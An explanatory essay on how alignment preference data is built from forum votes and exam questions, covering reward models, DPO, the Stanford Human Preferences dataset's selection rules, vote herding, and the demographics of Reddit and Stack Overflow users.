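# Whose preferences are encoded when alignment data comes from exam questions and web forums

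## What is preference data, and at which points do people's preferences enter it?

Preference data is used to teach a language model which of two answers is better. Each item contains a prompt (a question or instruction), two answers, and a mark for the better answer. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use this data late in training, after the model has learned to continue text from an enormous amount of writing. Most of the model's knowledge comes from that earlier stage, and preference data mainly changes how it answers. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same mid-sized model on 14 different preference datasets. Scores for factual knowledge barely changed, and all the resulting models were within about a point of each other, but the best of them gained more than 8 points on following instructions and on truthfulness.

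Some preference data comes from web forums and exams, which were created for other purposes. People post questions and answers on forums such as Reddit, Stack Exchange and Zhihu (a Chinese question-and-answer site), and readers vote. Civil servants and testing companies write exam questions with correct answers. Dataset builders collect both. The people who post, vote and write exams are not a cross-section of the people who will use the model, so the preferences it learns may differ from those of its users.

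### One preference pair

In an invented example, someone writes a prompt asking what to do about a brother who wants to borrow money but never repaid his last loan. Answer A advises refusing until he repays that loan. Answer B advises lending him whatever the writer can afford to lose, because he is family. An annotator (a person hired to compare answers) reads both and picks A. The prompt and the two answers, with A marked as chosen and B as rejected, make one preference pair, and the mark is called the preference label.

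Neither answer is mistaken, and plenty of people would pick B. For other pairs, the choice depends much less on who is judging. In *Lecture 8* of a course on this kind of training, Nathan Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a description of the ocean in lowercase letters only. One answer obeys and the other has capitals, so a few lines of code can supply the label. An exam's answer key resembles this example, while a forum thread about family trouble is closer to the loan example.

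Developers collect comparisons because, as Lambert notes, people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Annotators often also record how much better it is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Almost everyone then reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a slight preference for an answer gets the same label as a strong one.

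### From pairs to a trained model

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers gather prompts, each with one example answer and no rejected answer, and train the model to imitate the examples by raising the probability it gives to each next word. The people who wrote the examples still influence the model. If every example about family money recommends firm boundaries, the model already leans toward A before it is trained on any preference pairs.

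A reward model is a separate model, trained on preference pairs to give any answer a score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. The probability depends only on the gap between them, and it is one half when they are equal. For each pair, the reward model's penalty is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), and training lowers the average penalty. Suppose 100 people judge the loan pair and 60 pick A. The average penalty is lowest when the formula gives A a probability of 0.6, which happens when r_A exceeds r_B by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. For a 90% majority, the gap would be ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.20. Many datasets hold only one label per pair, so the reward model has to learn a 60–40 split from many similar pairs.

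The gap of 0.41 would be the same whether the other 40 people were a random scatter who found the choice close or everyone in the sample from one country. Lambert notes more generally that a reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the annotator's own culture into a single number. The developer then has the language model answer a set of prompts, scores the answers with the reward model, and adjusts the language model toward higher scores. A penalty, with a weight usually written β, keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started. The usual algorithm for this is proximal policy optimization (PPO).

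Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. It starts from the same goal, high scores with limited drift, and uses a mathematical fact about the best solution: an answer's score equals β times the log of how much training has multiplied that answer's probability, plus a constant shared by all answers to the prompt. Put that into the Bradley–Terry formula and the constant cancels. What remains is a penalty that applies to the language model itself, which Ivison and colleagues write in this form:

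loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, and σ(z) is 1/(1+exp(−z)). The loss falls as the chosen answer's probability rises relative to the rejected answer's, with both measured against the starting model.

The same algebra shows roughly what happens to the preference of the 40 people who chose B. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap/β). A typical β is 0.1, the value that worked best in the experiments for *COIG-P* (2025), a Chinese preference dataset with prompts from forums and a civil service test. With a gap of 0.41, the odds grow about 58-fold, so a model that started out evenly split would give A 98% of the time. Real training runs usually stop well short of the optimum, so 98% is better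 read as a limit than a forecast. Training still pushes the model toward the majority answer, and with a small β the model can favor that answer by a much larger margin than people did.

### Four points of entry

Before the loan pair reaches training, someone asks the question, someone writes the answers, someone judges them, and someone decides the pair is worth keeping. Different people may do these steps, and any step may be automated.

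The people who ask the questions determine which subjects the labels can cover. If none of them asks how to split the cost of a parent's care among siblings, there are no labels on that subject, and the reward model has to extrapolate from labels on other subjects. With PPO, askers also influence a second stage of training, because the model is trained on a further set of prompts that need no answers or labels of their own.

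The people who write the answers determine what a judge can choose between. Suppose both answers about the brother recommend a frank conversation with him. A judge who would rather have an uncle settle the matter can't record that preference, so the label will reflect a smaller difference between the answers, such as which one is worded more kindly.

People's preferences enter most visibly when they judge answers, but a label is not always the judge's own opinion. Companies that buy annotations agree on detailed instructions with the vendor, and Lambert reports that outsiders normally never see them. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 but later took them down. A paid worker's label therefore mixes the worker's taste with the employer's. Volunteers have no such instructions, and there is some evidence that this matters. Ivison and colleagues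 trained their model on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models. Its average on safety tests fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and to 58.1 with the 2024 votes. Training on comparisons by Anthropic's hired annotators raised the same average to 93.1. They suggest that Arena volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. That may be right, but Arena visitors also write the prompts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of their prompts from the effect of their judgments.

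Filtering gets the least attention. Dataset builders remove duplicates, badly formed questions and, often, pairs whose two answers scored nearly the same. Removing those pairs makes sense if the close scores reflect noise. But if they reflect disagreement between people, as they would about the loan, filtering removes the contested questions and makes the judges look more unanimous than they were.

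The table shows the usual arrangement for four kinds of data. The forum row includes datasets such as Stanford Human Preferences, whose labels come from Reddit votes. *COIG-P* is an example of the model-judged row, in which a language model, called a model judge, scores or compares answers in place of people.

| Data | Who asks | Who writes the answers | Who judges | Who filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
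| Forum | Forum users | Forum users | Voters on the forum | Moderators, then dataset builders |
| Exam | Test writers | Test writers | Test writers, through the answer key | Exam authority, then dataset builders |
| Crowdworker | Workers, users or researchers | Mostly language models | Paid workers under instructions | Vendor and developer |
| Model-judged | Forum users, test writers, older datasets | Language models | Model judges | Dataset builders, often with a language model |

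Forum users fill three of the four roles in the forum row but only one in the model-judged row, so "This dataset comes from Reddit" can describe very different datasets. Telling them apart requires a record of provenance (where each prompt, answer and label came from, and what was done to it).

### A working definition of "encoded"

A dataset encodes a group's preferences to the extent that it covers the questions the group asks and its labels predict what the group would choose. This definition is useful because it lets us test the claim that a dataset encodes the values of Redditors, or of Chinese examiners, when it would otherwise be hard to know what evidence would count against it.

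Researchers can measure coverage by sampling questions that members of the group ask and counting how many have a close match among the prompts. They can measure prediction by showing members the pairs with the labels hidden and counting how often their choices agree with the labels. Guessing would score 50%. The highest possible score is usually below 100% because members of a group disagree with each other. If 60% of a group prefer A in the loan pair, a label of A matches 60% of its members, and no single label can match more.

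This definition does not require that any member of the group took part. A model judge could, in principle, predict the choices of retired farmers in Gansu quite well. High agreement between the labels and a group's choices also proves little on pairs where everybody agrees. A label that ranks correct arithmetic above incorrect arithmetic predicts the choices of nearly every group, so we can't use it to tell whose preferences the dataset favours. We need pairs on which groups differ, and a dataset may contain few of them.

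One weakness of the definition is the phrase "would choose". Preferences drift over time and shift with the framing of a comparison, as Lambert stresses, so any measured agreement applies to a particular date and way of asking. The definition also covers only the dataset, so finding out whether a preference in the data shows up in the trained model requires a separate test.

### What the leading laboratories disclose

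For the most widely used models, outsiders can apply neither half of this definition, because the developers publish almost nothing about their preference data.

Anthropic comes closest to identifying the people whose preferences it collects. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material, and says that the company hires workers through data platforms for "preference selection" and other tasks. The card does not say which countries the workers live in or who writes the prompts they see. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which EU law requires, lists prompts and preference data as one type of training text. It adds that training may draw on chats from users who send feedback or otherwise allow it, and on employees' use of internal models, but it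 gives no proportions.

The data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states only that the company trained the model on "diverse datasets" and filtered them. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives more detail, listing user interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, synthetic data, and material commissioned from vendors and experienced professionals. It also includes community sites among the crawled sources, so forum text very probably reached the model in some form. The summary never mentions preference data, so it is impossible to tell whether forum questions or votes became preference pairs.

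The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* confirms that Google used "human-preference data" after the initial training, and the model's EU summary (Google, 2026) repeats the phrase. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) had asked Google for more detail about the earlier Gemini 2.5. In its answers, which appear in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google declined to name its sources of new human-made data, saying that details would help attackers. It did disclose that it gets synthetic prompts for improving reward models from models interacting with each other. That disclosure concerned safety training, so it may not apply to ordinary conversation.

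The questions to Google were part of a yearly survey. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 of them about the resources behind a model, including its data. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of those 34 points. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Stricter questions may explain part of the fall, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. IBM scored 95, so a company can answer nearly all of the questions if it wants to.

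EU law has since produced more documents but not much more detail. *GPAI Training Transparency*, an index from the AI Accountability Lab, counts 80 of the mandatory summaries and lists 46 models that seem to need one but whose summaries the lab could not find. It gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra a D+ for usefulness, Gemini 3 Pro a C, and Apertus, an open model from a Swiss public initiative, an A+.

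Few developers, even of open models, release their human preference data with a full account of how they collected it. Lambert calls this the most opaque part of the process, names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best exception, and notes that contracts with annotation vendors often forbid release. The evidence on whose preferences enter training therefore comes mostly from open datasets, many built by academics and volunteers from forum threads, exam questions and the output of other models. It is unknown how closely the private datasets resemble these.

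## How does a forum vote become a training label?

Readers on Reddit and Stack Exchange vote each answer up or down individually, and the site keeps a running total. Nobody asks them which of two answers is better, so a dataset builder who wants preference pairs has to construct the comparisons afterwards. The builder must decide how large a gap in votes counts as a preference and how to treat answers that had more time to collect votes.

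### From vote totals to good and bad answers

Anthropic did this early and on a large scale. Comparisons by paid workers are expensive, and its researchers wanted their reward models to learn more from each one. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) therefore trained the models on public pairs before using the scarcer comparisons. About 5.8 million pairs came from Stack Exchange votes and 1.1 million from Reddit votes. Another 1.4 million came from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism, with the restored text labeled as the better version.

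For Stack Exchange, they gave each answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

Each answer's score was the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounded to the nearest integer, and any answer with a negative total got −1. The researchers then drew two answers with different scores from each question, and skipped the question if there were none. Answers with 7 and 10 upvotes both score 3, so they never form a pair, while an answer with 12 upvotes scores 4 and is preferred to either. If the asker accepted an answer, it gained one point, which is about the effect of doubling its votes. For an answer with 127 upvotes, acceptance counts as much as 128 more upvotes.

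The Reddit rule was cruder. The researchers paired comment threads that were identical except for the last comment, and labeled the last comment with more upvotes as the better one. They used only the 50 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) they believed had the best data. These included relationship advice, so a thread like the one about the brother's loan could have supplied a pair.

Askell and colleagues then turned each pair in which answer A beat answer B into two new training pairs. In the first, A with the word GOOD in front beats A with the word BAD in front, and in the second, B with BAD beats B with GOOD. The model therefore learns which answers to call good without having to score A against B. When they later trained the model on 500 pairs from a new task, its accuracy was about 5 points higher than if it had first been trained on the original rankings. With 5,000 pairs, the advantage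 was 2 points.

The researchers suspect that a model often has to unlearn the forum's ranking before it can learn the next one. To test this, they invented an arbitrary ranking of 676 symbols, trained models on increasingly scrambled copies of it, and then taught each model the original. The more scrambled the copy, the more examples the model needed to learn the original, and past a certain point the first stage hurt more than it helped. Training on good/bad labels helped about as much as training on a moderately scrambled copy.

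Here the exact order of the forums' answers hindered training, and a coarser signal was more useful. This suggests that vote data doesn't simply transfer a forum's taste to a model. But the researchers measured accuracy on summaries, common sense and ethics questions, so we can't tell whether any of the forums' opinions remained after the later training.

### The rules of the Stanford dataset

Anthropic did not release its Reddit pairs. Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues made a public equivalent, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), with 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits. They describe the rules they used in its dataset card, *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

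They began with the 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time in each subreddit, because Reddit makes lower-ranked posts hard to retrieve. For each one, they used Reddit's search to find the 25 most similar posts, which gave up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. Votes therefore influence the prompts as well as the labels, because each question was chosen either for its high score or for its similarity to a high-scoring post.

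Only text posts from before 2023 qualified, and they had to be unedited, free of adult content and scored at least 10. Both comments in a pair had to be direct replies with scores of at least 2, and neither could come from a moderator, a deleted account or the asker. The makers took at most 50 comments from any post, but 50 eligible comments could in theory yield 1,225 pairs, so busy threads count for much more than quiet ones.

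Both comments in every SHP pair have a score of at least 2. Reddit computes a score as 1 plus upvotes minus downvotes, so even the rejected comment had more upvotes than downvotes. A reward model trained on SHP therefore gets no examples of answers that the forum voted down. The score also doesn't reflect how much voters disagreed. A comment with 300 upvotes and 260 downvotes has a score of 41, and so does a comment with 40 upvotes and no downvotes.

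Earlier comments tend to score higher because more people see them, so SHP includes a pair of comments only if the later one scored higher. Suppose someone comments at 9 a.m. and ends up with 40 points, and someone else comments at noon and ends up with 55. SHP labels the noon comment as preferred because it scored higher despite being visible for three fewer hours. If the 9 a.m. comment had 80 points instead, its lead might come from the three extra hours, so SHP excludes the pair.

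The card on Hugging Face gives two versions of this rule. In the introduction, the preferred comment is the later one, but in the list of selection criteria it is the one written "no later than" the other, which would keep exactly the pairs in which extra time could explain the lead. The second version is presumably a slip, because the data has a field called seconds_difference, which records how many seconds after the rejected comment the preferred one appeared, and it is never negative.

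So the chosen comment in every pair is the later one, except when both were posted in the same second. Because of this selection effect, the first comment can never be chosen, even if it is the best, since every pair it could win is dropped. Late commenters may also write differently, for instance by correcting earlier comments. Any such habit would correlate with being chosen, and a reward model could learn to reward the habit instead of quality.

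The one existing test of the rule, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), uses a different subreddit, r/WritingPrompts, where users write short stories in response to a suggested idea. The researchers paired stories that each had at least 10 upvotes, required a 25% gap between the two, and adopted SHP's timing rule. The chosen story was the longer one in 65% of the resulting pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer favored either side. A reward model trained on pairs matched by votes alone agreed with 65% of their test labels. Adding the timing rule raised this to 70%, though that model was strongly biased toward longer stories. Applying all the filters, including the length balancing, raised agreement further.

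Fein and colleagues built their test pairs with the same timing rule, so the improvement is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems. A model that had only learned to recognize late stories would also have improved. A fairer test would show people the two stories without vote counts and check which training set produces a model that better predicts their choices.

Some vote datasets do not correct for timing. Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired* contains more than 10 million pairs of answers in which one is rated higher than the other, with at most 10 pairs per question. Its listed processing steps do not include a timing correction.

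### What the pairs are about

| Subreddits | Pairs in SHP | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking and baking (two subreddits) | 98,014 | 25.4% |
| Engineering | 62,888 | 16.3% |
| Change My View | 41,646 | 10.8% |
| Academia | 35,253 | 9.1% |
| Questions about science fiction | 32,945 | 8.5% |
| Legal advice | 23,287 | 6.0% |
| Explain Like I'm Five | 21,676 | 5.6% |
| The other ten | 69,854 | 18.1% |

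A quarter of the dataset is about food. In the sample item on the dataset card, a cook with about ten pounds of raspberries asks how to break them down into individual seeds. One answer suggests an enzyme, and the other remarks on how raspberry stains fade.

This mix is partly deliberate. The makers looked for subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where people ask questions and value helpful replies. They also wanted comments "rooted in some objectivity" rather than entirely in personal experience, and they cite AskScience as a forum that fits and AskAmericans as one that does not. This is a sensible way to get cleaner labels, but it also removes many of the questions on which groups of people differ, and those questions are needed to tell whose preferences the dataset encodes. The loan to the brother, for example, does not clearly fit any of the 18 subreddits. The main exception is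 Change My View, where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

The makers trained a model to predict the labels. It got 72–73% of the test pairs right, ranging from 65% to 80% across subreddits. They warn that a model trained on one subreddit will do poorly on an unrelated one, for example if it is trained on cooking and tested on cars. If votes everywhere followed one general idea of a good answer, a model trained on cooking should do fairly well on cars. The poor transfer may mean that each forum rewards different things, or only that the model learned facts about food. The accuracy figures don't show which explanation is right.

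They also found that training on less data can work better. SHP includes pairs with scores of 3 and 2, which differ by a single vote. When they trained only on cooking pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, and used no more than five pairs per post, accuracy improved on most test pairs, including the close ones. One would expect this if most close scores reflect noise rather than real disagreement, though such a filter can remove both.

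### What a vote measures

Users may upvote a comment because they find it useful, agree with it or just find it funny. In a survey of Reddit users for *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), participants were likely to upvote 83.0% of the viewpoints they shared and 65.4% of those they did not. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of what earns positive feedback on Reddit, interprets scores as a community's approval, not as a guarantee of accuracy or quality. SHP's creators similarly warn that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

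Voters also see how others have voted. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik et al., 2013) measured how much this affects them in a randomized experiment on a site that works much like Reddit. MIT News reports that the experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, some of which were given an artificial upvote and others an artificial downvote. An artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Artificial downvotes attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting them, and the two effects cancelled out.

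*Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), an informal summary by one of the experimenters, reports little evidence that artificial votes worked by attracting people who would have voted that way anyway. The votes changed how favorably the same groups of users voted, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. Herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news. If SHP follows the same pattern, herding would affect Change My View more than engineering, and the pairs most likely to reveal people's values would have the least independent votes.

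Results on Reddit were different. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) followed 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. Their program randomly upvoted about a third of each group, downvoted another third, and left the rest alone for comparison. It checked all the scores four days later. One upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average but had no significant effect on the average score of comments. One downvote lowered the average score by 5% for posts and 37% for comments.

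The two sites order comments differently, which probably explains much of the contrast. The site in the earlier experiment sorted comments by recency, so a vote changed the score shown next to a comment but not the comment's position. On Reddit a vote also changes the comment's position, and long threads show only the top 200 comments by default. Glenski and Weninger suggest that a single early downvote can push a comment out of sight.

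SHP consists of comments, so the effect of downvotes is the one that matters for it. Suppose, in the earlier example of the 9 a.m. and noon comments, that an early downvote lowers a comment's score by exactly the average 37%. If the noon comment gets the downvote, its score falls from 55 to 35, below the 9 a.m. comment's 40, and the pair is left out of the dataset. In the version where the 9 a.m. comment had 80 points, a downvote on that comment lowers its score to 50. The noon comment now scores higher, so a pair that would otherwise have been left out is included. One early downvote can therefore add or remove a pair, but it can't reverse a label, because the preferred comment in SHP is always the later one.

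Real effects are much less regular than this. Most comments in the experiment never received any votes, and a few very high scores dominate the averages, so a typical pair may be unaffected while some popular threads change a great deal. SHP's makers acknowledge that the labels might have been different if users had voted without seeing the current score.

### A reward model trained on votes alone

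Even if the votes were independent, a reward model trained on them might fail to predict what people want from an assistant, whose answers look quite different from forum comments. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023).

They started with 905,000 Stack Exchange posts, each with at least one pair of answers in which the higher had 30% more upvotes than the lower. Unlike most builders, they kept the strength of the preference. Their training penalty for a pair was

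loss = max(0, λ − [f(chosen) − f(rejected)]), with λ = log₁₀(votes for chosen / votes for rejected)

where f is the score that the model gives an answer. The penalty reaches zero once the gap between the scores is at least λ. An answer with 100 votes should beat an answer with 10 by a full point, while 13 votes against 10 require a gap of only 0.11.

For the test, language models such as GPT-4 and ChatGPT answered 500 difficult research questions, and at least three annotators compared each pair of answers. The model trained only on forum votes matched the annotators' preferences 38.3% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. In pairs comparing GPT-4 with ChatGPT, the annotators preferred GPT-4 94% of the time, and the vote-trained model agreed with them 28% of the time.

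A score that far below chance means that the model had learned a preference, but the wrong one for these answers. Rosset and colleagues blame differences in style between people and language models, noise in the votes, and the lack of off-topic answers on Stack Exchange. They first added training pairs in which an answer to the question beats an answer to a related question. Agreement should have risen if the lack of off-topic answers had been the main problem, but it fell to 34.2%. They then added pairs of answers written by ChatGPT, in which the answer with access to relevant evidence beats the one without, and agreement rose to 56.5%. The biggest gain came when the model first saw machine-written answers, so style may have caused most of the failure, but the same step also taught a preference for evidence, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

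With all the added pairs, agreement reached 66.8%, slightly above the 65.4% that GPT-4 achieved as a judge. The added pairs follow principles that researchers at Microsoft chose, such as relevance, truthfulness and thoroughness, so the improved model reflects both those principles and the votes of Stack Exchange readers.

Votes may still accurately represent the preferences of the people who cast them. The labels may predict quite well which of two forum answers a forum reader would choose, but predict badly which of two machine-written answers a paid annotator would choose. The annotators also preferred ChatGPT's answers to the forum's top-voted human answers by 57% to 43%.

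### Vote data in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still train on votes, usually mixed with other labels. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) used a version of *RLHFlow*, a collection of open preference datasets, with about 796,000 pairs. Of these, 93,301 (12%) came from SHP, while the largest share, 43%, came from UltraFeedback, which has labels from GPT-4. Reddit voters therefore influence a reward model trained on this mixture, but much less than a single language model does.

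Researchers also use SHP as a standard test. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) evaluated a method for steering models on 1,000 of its pairs, and *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) divided 600 pairs among five simulated participants. The second paper explains that the labels come from votes and that the preferred comment is the later one. Other papers describe the labels less precisely. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes the preferred answer as the one "annotated as more helpful by Reddit users", although the users voted on comments rather than annotating them, and nobody asked them about helpfulness. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it as the one with more upvotes but omits the timing. A reader who relied on these descriptions alone would take the labels for direct judgments.

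Votes have also become a standard for judging fiction. *EnGRICH* (2026) used LitBench story pairs to train and test model judges that write a critique before choosing between the two stories. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the LitBench pairs and found that the winning stories often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humor, while many of the losing stories felt dry or were hard to follow. A judge trained on these labels learns what r/WritingPrompts users upvote, which is not quite the same as good writing.

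A forum's voters and the people who write its answers can also influence a model in different ways. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, studied this with SHP and Stack Exchange, where people supply both the answers and the votes. They trained models to imitate all the answers to a question, weighting each answer in proportion to exp(λs), where s is its standardized vote score. Every answer counts equally when λ = 0, but when λ = 1 and a question has two answers, one scoring +1 and the other −1, the higher-scoring answer gets 88% of the weight.

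As λ moved away from zero, the models became worse at predicting human-written answers they had not seen, whether the weights favored popular or unpopular answers. Randomly shuffling the weights among the answers worsened their predictions at least as much, so the decline comes from the uneven weighting itself rather than the voters' particular taste. DPO on pairs of human-written answers had a similar effect when the starting model had already learned to imitate those answers. Training on votes moves a model toward the answers voters like and away from the full range of answers forum members give. Someone whose way of answering rarely wins votes therefore has less influence on the model than if the developer had trained on every answer equally.

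A newer method uses what people write on forums and ignores the votes. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) start with 60,000 texts from a large web collection that includes Stack Exchange. A language model turns each text into a question that a reader might ask and checks that the text contains enough information to answer it. The model in training then writes several answers. A judge model scores them using the original text as a reference, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair.

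Tan and colleagues give the example of a post by someone who prefers to cook steak in a cast-iron pan. The question is how best to cook a steak, and an answer that recommends the pan is labeled as chosen, while one that recommends the grill is labeled as rejected. One person's opinion is enough to determine this label, provided that the judge reads it correctly, whereas a label based on votes would depend on other readers' opinions. They checked the judge on 202 pairs and found that the reference text raised its agreement with GPT-4 Turbo by 6 to 8 points on average. But GPT-4 Turbo is another language model, so agreement with it isn't evidence that the people who wrote the texts would have picked the same answers.

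## Who asks, answers and votes on these forums?

Reddit and Stack Exchange publish vote totals without the voters' names, so dataset builders can't check whether the voters were mostly men, mostly Americans or mostly under 30. The closest substitute is a survey of each site's users, but such surveys cover whole sites, while datasets draw on particular sections. According to SHP's Hugging Face card, no demographic information is available for single subreddits. Nobody can say whether the cooks and bakers whose votes supply a quarter of SHP resemble the engineering readers who supply a sixth of it.

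### Reddit

The best figures on Reddit come from Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. It surveyed 5,511 US adults between January and June 2026, and 25% said they use the site. The share varies a great deal from group to group:

| | Highest use | Lowest use |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–29: 40% | 65 and over: 6% |
| Education | College graduates: 36% | High school or less: 12% |
| Household income | $100,000 or more: 36% | Under $30,000: 16% |
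| Race and ethnicity | Asian: 43% | Hispanic: 19% |
| Area | Suburban: 29% | Rural: 16% |
| Party (including leaners) | Democrats: 32% | Republicans: 20% |
| Sex | Men: 27% | Women: 23% |

College graduates are about a third of American adults but, at the rates in the table, about half of the country's Reddit users. People with no education beyond high school are well over a third of adults but about a fifth of users, and people aged 65 and over are more than a fifth of adults but about a twentieth of users.

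The gap between men and women on Reddit is now small, at least in the United States. In 2023, SHP's makers described Reddit's users as disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. The posts in SHP all date from before 2023, when fewer people used the site. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports that 18% of US adults used Reddit in 2021 and 26% in 2025, though Pew switched from telephone interviews to web and mail in between, which may explain part of the rise. The 2026 figures therefore describe Reddit's current users better than they describe the people who voted on SHP's comments.

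Even estimates of how many Americans use Reddit depend on how the pollster finds people. Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit* reports 45% for the summer of 2025, while Pew reports 26% for the first half of that year. Verasight recruits part of its panel through text messages and online targeting, which probably brings in people who spend a lot of time online. Pew mails invitations to random addresses, and in 2025 nearly half of its respondents filled in a paper form. Both pollsters weight their results by age, sex and education, but this can't correct for heavy internet use, because a 70-year-old recruited online probably still spends more time online than most 70-year-olds. Pew's figure is probably more accurate.

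The largest imbalance on Reddit is between countries, which Pew's surveys can't show because they cover only Americans. Reddit told investors that a little under half of its daily users were in the United States at the end of 2024, while Americans are about 4% of the world's population.

### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, the programming site that dominates the Stack Exchange network, surveys developers every year. The latest survey (Stack Overflow, 2026) covers 30,903 responses from 169 countries. The company stopped asking about gender after the 2022 survey, in which roughly nine in ten respondents were men. Much of that imbalance comes from the profession, but a reward model trained on the site's votes would still reflect it.

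In the 2025 survey, 49% of the 22,807 answers to one question about the site came from people aged 18 to 34 (Stack Overflow, 2025). Estimates in *Developer Ecosystem*, from the programming-tool company JetBrains, imply that 64% of the world's professional developers are under 35. These rough figures suggest that the respondents are somewhat older than the profession. Of the respondents, 76% had used the site for at least six years, and under 3% for less than one.

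The relevant population for a general-purpose chatbot extends well beyond developers. JetBrains's age groups add up to 19.6 million professionals, about one person in 400 worldwide.

The survey's respondents may not resemble the site's users either. Stack Overflow recruited them mainly through messages on the site, its blog, newsletters, banner ads and social media, which highly engaged users were more likely to notice, according to the notes in its *How do you feel about the length of the survey this year?* (2025). The survey software also blocks people in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Crimea. Stack Overflow warned in *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) that some users in China may also have trouble reaching the survey.

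Small countries are hard to study even when their developers respond. The OECD's *Stack Overflow Survey*, a set of charts based on the same data, includes only countries with more than 500 respondents. Some survey organizers try to correct for an unbalanced sample. JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem 2025 Methodology* (2025), for example, describes cutting the share of one over-represented group by 10%. Stack Overflow's notes for 2025 list no such correction.

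### Zhihu and Baidu Tieba

There seems to be no evidence as good as Pew's for Zhihu or for Baidu Tieba, a Chinese site with a separate message board for each topic. A pollster would have to ask a random sample of Chinese adults which sites they use, then break the answers down by age, education and region. Zhihu, a listed company, reports its number of monthly users to investors, but that number doesn't show whether the people voting are students in Beijing or factory workers in Henan.

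Zhihu has a reputation for educated, urban users, and Tieba for a younger and more varied crowd. Those reputations may be accurate, but they can't be used to compare each site's users with China's population, as Pew's figures can for Reddit and the United States. Reddit users are more likely than other Americans to have a degree, and Zhihu users may also be more likely than other Chinese adults to have one, but the American figures don't show how large that difference would be.

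### From users to voters

Most forum users rarely do more than read. In 2025, Stack Overflow asked respondents how often they take part in its Q&A by asking, answering, voting or commenting. The first two columns below give their answers. The third gives an assumed number of contributions per year for each group, and the last gives the share of total activity each group would have under those assumptions.

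| How often they take part | Share of respondents | Assumed times per year | Share of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.9% | 0 | 0% |
| Less than once a year | 37.5% | 0.5 | 1% |
| Less than once every 2–3 months | 14.2% | 3 | 3% |
| Monthly or less | 7.5% | 9 | 4% |
| Weekly or a few times a month | 5.9% | 36 | 13% |
| A few times a week | 2.4% | 150 | 22% |
| Daily or almost daily | 1.0% | 300 | 19% |
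| Several times a day | 0.6% | 1,000 | 37% |

On these assumptions, the 4% of respondents in the last three rows account for about 79% of all activity. The most speculative assumption is that people who take part several times a day do so 1,000 times a year, but halving that to 500 only lowers the share to 74%. Engaged users were more likely to take the survey, so these heavy contributors are probably less than 4% of everyone who uses the site.

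The question doesn't separate voters from askers, who influence a dataset in different ways. Stack Overflow also asked people to rank what they most want to do on a visit, which gives only a rough indication of the difference. Reading and voting on comments came first, finding an existing answer through a search second, asking a question third, voting on questions and answers fifth, and answering sixth. The ranking measures interest, though, and someone who would like to ask a question may never do it.

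About a third of the respondents consider themselves members of the community, while 46% say they aren't really members or aren't at all. Among newcomers, 30.5% feel they belong, compared with 28.7% of people with three to five years on the site. Stack Overflow suggests that this could be due to features such as Staging Ground, where experienced users help newcomers improve a question before it appears publicly.

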